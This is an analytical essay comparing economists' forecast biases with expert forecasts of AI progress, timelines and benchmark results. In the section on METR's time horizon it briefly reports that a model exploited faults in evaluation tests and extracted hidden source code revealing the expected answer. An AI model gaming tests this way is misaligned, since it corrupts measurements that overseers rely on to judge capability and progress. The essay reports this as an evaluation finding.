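The consensus underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, though the evidence was statistically clear in only 9. Individuals overreacted in 14, with clear evidence in 8. When a typical panelist raised her growth forecast sharply, growth tended to fall short of her new forecast, whereas growth tended to exceed the consensus after the consensus rose. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, individuals underreacted too.

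Both patterns can hold because forecasters see different pieces of news. Suppose everyone starts with the same forecast and then sees a private signal, which equals the truth plus some random noise. Because of the noise, each forecaster should move only a fraction K of the way toward her signal. Suppose she actually moves a fraction w. Over many forecasts, the slopes are

individual slope = K/w − 1

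consensus slope = 1/w − 1

The individual slope is negative whenever w is larger than K. The consensus slope is positive whenever w is less than 1, because noise cancels out in a large panel, so the panel should have moved all the way to the average signal. If forecasters should move 40% of the way (K = 0.4) and actually move 60% (w = 0.6), the individual slope is −0.33 because each panelist overreacts to her own information. The consensus slope is 0.67 because none of them reacts to what the others know.

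In this example, forecasters react to their news 50% more than they should. Bordalo and colleagues estimated about the same average overreaction with a more elaborate model, and they attribute it to people exaggerating the likelihood of whatever the latest news seems to point to. The data also fit the idea that panelists see different news or interpret it differently. In about three quarters of the surveys, fewer than 80% of the Philadelphia panelists revised their growth forecasts in the same direction. Hardly any left their forecasts unchanged, so forgetting to update doesn't explain why the consensus is slow.

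The IMF's forecasts partly test this explanation. The IMF publishes one forecast per country instead of an average of many, so its forecasts should have less of the slowness that comes from averaging. Their slopes in Nordhaus's test were lower than those of the consensus, but they were not zero, so some of the slowness must have another cause.

Random noise in the answers could produce false evidence of individual overreaction. If a panelist types 3.5% when she means 3%, her upward revision and her forecast are both too high. Bordalo and colleagues dealt with this by using revisions for one quarter to predict errors for a different quarter, and still found overreaction.

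The evidence that the consensus underreacts is hard to use for correcting new forecasts, because each slope comes from the full set of data, including years that had not happened when most of the forecasts were made. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2020), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, tried to predict the errors using only data available at the time, and found that revisions no longer helped. As they point out, this doesn't rule out underreaction, but it does mean that a reader who had pushed each new consensus forecast further in the direction of its latest revision would probably not have gained much.

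### Rewards for standing out and for fitting in

The discussion so far assumes that forecasters report what they believe. Economists have theories of why forecasters might not, but the theories differ on the direction of the distortion.

In 1999, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum argued that employers reward forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy. In a simple example, twenty forecasters all believe there is an 80% chance of 2% growth and a 20% chance of no growth. The press praises whoever is right, and they share the credit equally. If all twenty predict 2%, each can expect 4% of the credit (80% divided by 20). One who switched to predicting zero could expect 20%, because she would get all the credit if she were right. Forecasters will therefore keep switching until sixteen predict 2% and four predict zero, when everyone can expect 5%.

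The twenty forecasters have identical beliefs but give different forecasts, and the four who predict zero growth don't think zero is the most likely outcome. The average forecast is still 1.6%, the mean growth rate that each of them expects. In a contest like this, the panel's forecasts are informative as a group even when an individual's forecast is a poor guide to her beliefs.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen described in 2006 how forecasters in a winner-take-all contest exaggerate their private information, for much the same reason as in the example. They also described how forecasters who want clients to think them well informed play their information down. Suppose everyone expected 2% growth, and a forecaster's own data point to 6%. She trusts the data halfway, so she expects 4%. Clients who know her methods can infer from a forecast of 4% that her data pointed to 6%. If growth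 then turns out to be 4%, as she expects, they will conclude that her data were poor. She can make the data look better by forecasting 3%, which suggests that they pointed to 4%.

Individual overreaction fits the contest theories and counts against the idea that forecasters mainly shade their forecasts toward the expected answer. Laster and his coauthors also found support in another Blue Chip survey, where how far forecasters stayed from the consensus depended on the type of firm they worked for. But if publicity were the main cause, forecasters should behave differently when they are anonymous. Blue Chip publishes its forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia survey keeps them anonymous. The table compares the two surveys on three interest rates that both cover.

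| Interest rate | Individual slope, anonymous | Individual slope, named | Spread of forecasts, anonymous | Spread of forecasts, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month Treasury | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ten-year Treasury | −0.19 | −0.18 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Top-rated corporate bonds | −0.22 | −0.14 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The named forecasters didn't overreact or disagree more than the anonymous ones. This is fairly good evidence against publicity as the main explanation, though panelists may send the Philadelphia Fed the same forecasts they already gave their clients. (The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points, and the periods differ slightly.)

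There is some evidence that forecasters move toward the consensus. Bordalo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jeffrey Fuhrer, which found that Philadelphia panelists whose forecasts were above the consensus tended to revise them down afterwards, while those below it tended to revise up. They may feel safer forecasting what others forecast, but they could equally be revising sensibly, since the consensus contains information that an individual lacks.

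A third possibility is that forecasters consider it worse to miss in one direction than in the other. An employer might forgive an economist for being too gloomy but not for being too cheerful. This should bias forecasts in one direction, but the average error for most variables was close to zero. Interest rate forecasts were too high by about half a percentage point, probably because rates fell for most of the period and forecasters were slow to accept it.

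In the data, most of forecasters' behaviour looks much the same whether or not they have an audience. Incentives may well affect some forecasters, though, particularly those who depend on publicity.

### How AI timelines have moved

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale invented by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

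The averages changed little, but some individual answers changed much more. In nine months, 15% of the 264 raised their answer by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. Electricity and agriculture are only one level apart, so these were large changes. These people may have been reacting to different news, like the economists, or they may just have answered a hard question differently the second time. We can't tell which from a single revision per person, and Nordhaus's test needs at least two.

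The AI Futures Project has revised more often. It lengthened its timelines during 2025, then began to shorten them. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave new median dates for the arrival of an automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

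Part of this change came from new data on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that it doubled every 5.5 months, and they shortened this to 4 months and 4.5 months respectively. At Kokotajlo's new rate, six doublings take 24 months instead of 33. Another part came from a new judgment about how capable an automated coder must be. Kokotajlo had assumed that it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

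The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August, and much earlier in November. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines and gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November everyone in the group expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large was under 4% in even the group's most aggressive model.

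A large revision is reasonable if the news is large enough. But METR was uncertain about how much Anthropic had sped up. It put the company's overall rate of progress at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would have been small. The formula for individual forecasters suggests that people err by treating a signal like this as more precise than it is.

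Others disagreed about whether forecasters had reacted too much or too late. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the case for much shorter timelines was clear, since AI was contributing more to research than expected and improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but thought many people were only correcting an earlier failure to update, because they could have learned much the same from what the companies had been saying for months. He also worried that some were now going too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

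Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but decided after a few weeks that people were updating too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR's report measured how much AI was speeding up AI research, but had no evidence on whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else, which is what people with long timelines usually doubt. This is a good objection to the shorter dates for superintelligence, but it does little to weaken the case for an early superhuman AI researcher.

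The group has made too few revisions to show whether they are serially correlated. All three in 2026 went in the same direction, which is consistent with the slow adjustment that Nordhaus described. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would agree a quarter of the time, and the revisions in 2025 went in the opposite direction. Distinguishing a slope of 0.35 from zero would take at least 33 pairs of revisions, or about eight years of quarterly updates. An and colleagues had 1,306 pairs. Counting more people would help less than one might expect, because they tend to react to the same few reports.

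The numbers are also not quite comparable, because the group switched its main milestone from the automated coder to the superhuman researcher, and since August its forecasts have explicitly assumed that nobody slows AI development down. Individual answers are noisy as well. A reader commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* described where their own dates stood, then corrected the description after a closer look, adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". An answer that is too early by accident will probably be followed by a later one, so such noise pushes successive revisions in opposite directions and can hide slow adjustment.

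Even a long series of revisions in one direction would not prove bias. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar (2018), in *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve*, describe the "peso problem". People who rightly allow for a devaluation of the Mexican peso will look biased in any period when no devaluation happens. AI timelines have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, so that her average arrival date is ten years away. Every year that passes without AGI, she makes the date one year later. Her revisions look completely predictable, but each year there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive and make the date nine years earlier. Her average expected revision is therefore zero (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9).

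Nordhaus's argument applies to averages and probabilities, but most AI forecasters publish medians, which can drift predictably even if the forecaster makes no mistake. A better record for this purpose would be one person's probability, restated every few months, that a given event will happen before a fixed date.

### What AI forecasters stand to gain

People whose income depends on AI, or on forecasting it, can gain or lose by what they predict. Laboratory leaders need to raise money and recruit staff, and both are easier if investors and recruits expect AI to transform the economy soon. Academics may lose standing if they repeat what colleagues regard as hype, though a bold claim can also bring them attention and grants. Predicting that AGI is fifty years away carries little risk for them, because most will have retired by then. Safety advocates get more attention and donations if people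 think the danger is close, but lose credibility if they raise the alarm too early.

All of this is conjecture. The documented effects come from economics, where they are modest, and a motive doesn't show that anyone's forecast changed because of it. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join an AI company or a safety organization.

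Self-interest alone doesn't explain the available cases. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, as one would expect from a company that benefits from excitement. A safety researcher put the chance at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, although a safety advocate might be expected to favour early dates. The AI Futures Project wants governments or companies to slow AI down, and its short timelines support the case for doing so, but it published longer ones in 2025 when the evidence seemed to call for them.

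Anthropic also had reason to be cautious when it filed to sell shares in 2026, because misleading investors in such a document can bring lawsuits. The company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. If so, the company was claiming less than the outside evidence supported, and the risk of lawsuits may have outweighed its wish to impress investors.

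A forecast from someone with a motive can still be informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will automate AI research within three years. If it will, company researchers have a 90% chance of publicly predicting it. If it won't, enthusiasm and self-interest still give them a 60% chance of doing so. Hearing the prediction should then raise the probability only to 27%, while its absence should lower it to 6%. The AI Futures Project reasons similarly. It gives little weight to company researchers who expect automation soon, but says that if none of them did, that would be a good reason to doubt that automation is near.

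## How expert forecasts about AI have scored so far

A forecaster's motives matter less once the forecast can be checked against an outcome, and a few dozen AI forecasts now can be. Most of them underestimated progress. People who expected very fast progress predicted AI test scores a year ahead quite well, but even they far underestimated AI companies' revenue.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the expert panel, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some that would be settled within two or three years and others about catastrophic risks by 2100. The organizers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-run forecasts were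 correlated with particular views about the distant future.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

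| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. A forecast that gave this a 2.3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.95, and one that gave it 8.6% gets 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

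The experts gave all four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, so the results would favor the experts by 65 to 1. But the outcomes were not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models drove all four. Treated as a single test, they favor the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

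The results for green technology give another reason to be cautious about the experts' lead on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time it made them less accurate. Their forecasts about AI may have been more accurate only because they were more optimistic about technology in general.

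Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants did not beat either of two naive forecasts, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend. But many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. "No change" does well on such questions, just as someone who never predicts a recession is right nearly nine times in ten. It would have done very badly on the questions about AI benchmarks, where scores rose even faster than the participants expected. The average over all 38 questions is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone foresaw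 AI progress.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

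### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's superforecasters were mostly cautious about AI. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, surveyed people with the opposite inclination. Around the start of 2025, it collected 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, later analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

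The first five rows of the table list benchmarks relevant to AI's ability to do AI research. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while some people were still answering.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
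| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecaster predicted more than 90% of the rise in scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, while a forecast of no change would have missed all of it. The forecasters predicted about three quarters of the rise on OSWorld and less than 60% of the rise on Cybench, and they overestimated the rise on SWE-bench. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because hacking skill would bring scrutiny.

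The respondents' 80% ranges were also well calibrated, containing the outcome 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks. That is much better than the economists did when forecasting more than a year ahead. However, only about 4 in 10 respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

The revenue ranges were far too narrow. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, the companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also said they were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year, while revenue actually grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

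The forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so they did not consistently overrate or underrate AI's effects on the world. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own assessment of the risks its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised its rating for all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could grade that forecast. As with the expert panel's vote on AGI, the forecasters had to predict how people would judge the technology as well as how it would develop.

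Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because there was less good data to extrapolate. The benchmark data had problems too. The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose tests had scored the same model, o3, at 18.7%. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, and the share of successful ranges in the table may still be based on that figure. Economists also have to choose between early and revised figures for GDP, but the definition of GDP doesn't change halfway through the year.

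FrontierMath forecasts are also a small example of overreaction. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it afterward.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but were about equally accurate. The others scored slightly better, but the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.39).

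### Two Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and similar estimates from superforecasters and the public.

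A year later, in September 2026, AI played a large part in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That November, it played a large part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. At the time, a forecast on the website Metaculus still pointed to a proof in about 2035.

The experts' medians are close to what a very simple rule would have produced. If solutions arrive at random at a rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one within t years is

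1 − exp(−t / 25)

Starting from September 2025, this gives a 9% chance by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' forecasts for the first two dates therefore match what we would expect if mathematicians kept working at their old pace and AI shared the credit for whatever they solved. That may be a coincidence, because the individual answers varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

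In their written explanations, many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore this or dismiss it as company talk. Some pointed out that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still a long way from contributing anything substantial to the prize problems.

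Hassabis had an obvious interest in optimism, but his timing was off by about two months, while the institute's president, who had no product to sell, was badly wrong. Executives make many predictions, so one case isn't enough reason to believe them, but it does show that dismissing a claim entirely because of who made it can lead us to miss a good forecast.

However, the experts' forecast for 2027 will probably count as a good one under the panel's own rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's reports, explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years' wait after publication. AI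 counts as having "substantially assisted" only if five mathematicians in the field agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the result would probably not have existed without it.

A proof from September 2026 therefore can't qualify before September 2028. The question for 2027 will resolve as "no", and a forecast of 10% will earn a Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been whether AI would help to solve a problem by then, the same forecast would score 0.81. Even the question for 2030 is still open, because the institute took more than seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier.

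Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027. Half the experts gave 10% or more to an outcome the rules made nearly impossible, so many of them must have missed the rule or answered the question as an ordinary reader would. In that case, their answers were forecasts about mathematics, and they were too low. Mayland's 40% for 2030 was twice the median, mostly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

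### METR's time horizon

The panel has also forecast METR's time horizon. METR gives an AI model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people need for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form:

log odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its odds of success are even, and at its 80% time horizon the odds are 4 to 1. If the odds halve whenever the task length doubles, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The two are easy to confuse, and a figure for one can look like a badly wrong figure for the other.

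In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

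The 80% horizon could grow by only another 10% in nearly eight months without exceeding the experts' median forecast. METR published new measurements in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of those tasks was doubling every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so it needs converting to an 80% horizon before it can be compared with the forecast.

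Two rough estimates are both well above 3.4 hours. In March the best model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, roughly eight times the longest 80% horizon on record in April. Dividing a 40-hour week by eight gives the first estimate, 5 hours. The second starts from 3.1 hours in May and doubles every 3.6 months, reaching about 11 hours by late November.

The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implied doubling about every seven months, which was the long-run trend, but progress had already sped up. Doubling every four months, the more recent rate on METR's chart, would have given 6.4 hours. The Philadelphia panel made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when it kept forecasting the old rate of productivity growth several years into a boom.

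Much of the error also came from underestimating what AI could already do. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and doesn't test them all, so its published record lags behind what the companies have. Forecasters who started from 1.5 hours therefore started too low.

The panel's median expert expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. Models passed eight hours in October 2026 under the second of the two rough conversions, but were still just short of it in November under the first.

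On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, published a forecast of the 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The best measurement at the time was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

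Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew her January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. It seemed implausible to her that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and her new guess was more than 100 hours. If the figure of one working week that METR reported in November is a 50% horizon, then her January median was too low, the outcome was near her 80th percentile, and her revised guess may turn out too high. The original forecast would then be better than she thought, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

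She had good reasons to distrust the measurement. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her whole range for the end of the year. METR warns on its page that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cheating by models also makes the results harder to trust. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

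Surprises have gone in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) revisits arguments for very fast progress that Ryan Greenblatt had found reasonably compelling. If they were right, models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The doubling time had fallen to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but by much less than those arguments implied. Greenblatt had taken the eight-hour horizon seriously as a possibility, but it was not his median forecast, so it shouldn't count as a miss of the same kind.

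### Tasks with no answer key

The forecasts above mostly concern tasks that a computer can grade. Their relevance to AGI timelines depends on whether progress on such tasks carries over to other work, and some recent evidence suggests that it carries over poorly.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) also found uneven abilities when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could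 not find an upper limit to its ability with the tasks it had. But on an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

A test on ordinary office work supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI ability.

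In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. METR had not measured the best models on 1 September 2026, so Naam used Epoch AI's index to estimate their 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

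Some gap is to be expected. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a task it counts as two hours might take far less time for a company's own engineer who already knows the project.

Another part of the gap could come from the 80% threshold. Naam's readers objected that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of them are, because the data are missing or the idea was wrong. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, this alone makes the measured horizon four times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

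Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A fixed share of impossible tasks would not explain this, because it would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, and it leaves out Anthropic, which has published less and may be further ahead. But if the finding holds up, people who infer an AGI date from the time horizon are assuming too fast a rate of progress, and their dates would be too early.

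The time horizon also has a weakness as a basis for extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While models were crossing that range, growth in the time horizon probably somewhat overstated how much they had improved. Above 30 minutes the usual assumption was close to correct, so this weakness explains little of the error in forecasts made in 2026.

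None of this makes the forecasts more accurate, because they were about benchmark scores, which rose faster than the forecasters predicted. But it does affect what we can infer from their errors. The expert panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and much of that work seems closer to designing a good test than to passing one. An expert could therefore have greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath and still be right about 2050.

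### Why the sample is weak

Even on a generous count, the results above cover fewer than twenty AI outcomes, and most of them depend on the same few companies improving the same kind of model. The tournament's benchmark questions, the Olympiad, the 2025 benchmarks and the time horizon are therefore closer to one surprise than to a dozen separate ones. Economists' seven forecasts of productivity from 1992 to 1998 had the same problem.

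The people who write forecasting questions rarely ask about events that seem certain to happen or certain not to, because the answers would be dull. This makes forecasters look less accurate than they would on a random selection of questions about AI, but it shouldn't by itself make them look too pessimistic.

Grading forecasts early can make forecasters seem to have underestimated AI even when they didn't. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of being reached in any year. After a year, AI has probably reached about one of them. Anyone who grades only that milestone will see that she gave it a 10% chance and conclude that she underestimated AI, although the other nine forecasts are still open. The same selection effect draws attention to the Olympiad and the Millennium problems, so some of the apparent pessimism about them may be an illusion.

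Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem, because a forecast can turn out too high as easily as too low. Forecasts on these questions have also tended to be too low, though less strongly. Forecasters underestimated all three of the tournament's benchmarks and the 80% time horizon. For 2025 they underestimated four of the five benchmarks, two of them by a tiny amount.

So there is reasonable evidence against the common suspicion that AI experts exaggerate what AI will do in the next year or two. There is much less evidence about their accuracy over longer periods. The longest of these forecasts with a known outcome covered about three years, while the expert panel's median date for AGI was 24 years away.

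## How far the economic record carries over to AI timelines and risk estimates

Nobody has yet graded an AI forecast that ran for much more than three years, so the economists' record is still the best long one available. But people can use it to argue for opposite conclusions about AI. One is an argument against alarm:

1. Economists have good data and still fail to predict most recessions a year ahead.
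2. AI experts have worse data, and AGI or an AI catastrophe would be much stranger than a recession.
3. Alarming forecasts about AI therefore deserve little weight.

The other is an argument against calm:

1. Economists usually expect next year to be normal, so they miss most large departures from the recent past.
2. AGI or an AI catastrophe would be a large departure from the recent past.
3. Calm forecasts about AI therefore deserve little weight.

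### What each argument assumes

The premises are roughly true, but neither conclusion follows. Economists missed recessions because they rarely predicted them, and the predictions they did make were informative. When the consensus in April predicted a recession for the following year, one was about three times as likely as usual. If AI experts behaved like economists, their warnings would deserve more attention than their reassurances. So the argument against alarm also depends on AI experts giving warnings almost as often when there is no danger as when there is. That could be true, since some of them benefit from giving warnings. But the economic record contains only one good example of a false alarm, the recession economists expected in 2023.

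To conclude that AGI or a catastrophe is likely, we need some reason beyond distrust of experts' calm forecasts. If we ignore an economist's forecast of growth, the chance of a recession is still only its usual 12%.

The table shows what a forecast as informative as the economists' April consensus would do to three starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | After a calm forecast | After an alarming forecast |
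|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 34% |
| 50% | 49% | 82% |

These figures would be wrong for AI experts, who give warnings far more often than economists do. But they show why the two arguments can't settle anything. Someone who decides to ignore the experts keeps the probability they started with, whether that was 1% or 50%. We can get a starting probability for recessions by counting past ones, but there are no past cases of AGI to count.

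### Later, earlier or wider

The economic record gives no good reason to move the experts' median date for AGI earlier or later. The Philadelphia panel expected too little productivity growth in the 1990s, which is like predicting AGI too late, and too much in 2004, which is like predicting it too early. Long-range growth forecasts have mostly been too optimistic, but short-range AI forecasts have mostly been too cautious.

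Economists' overconfidence carries over better. When individual forecasters predicted one to two years ahead, their squared errors averaged two to four times the variance implied by their own forecasts. AI experts are predicting much further ahead and have had less practice, so their ranges are probably too narrow as well.

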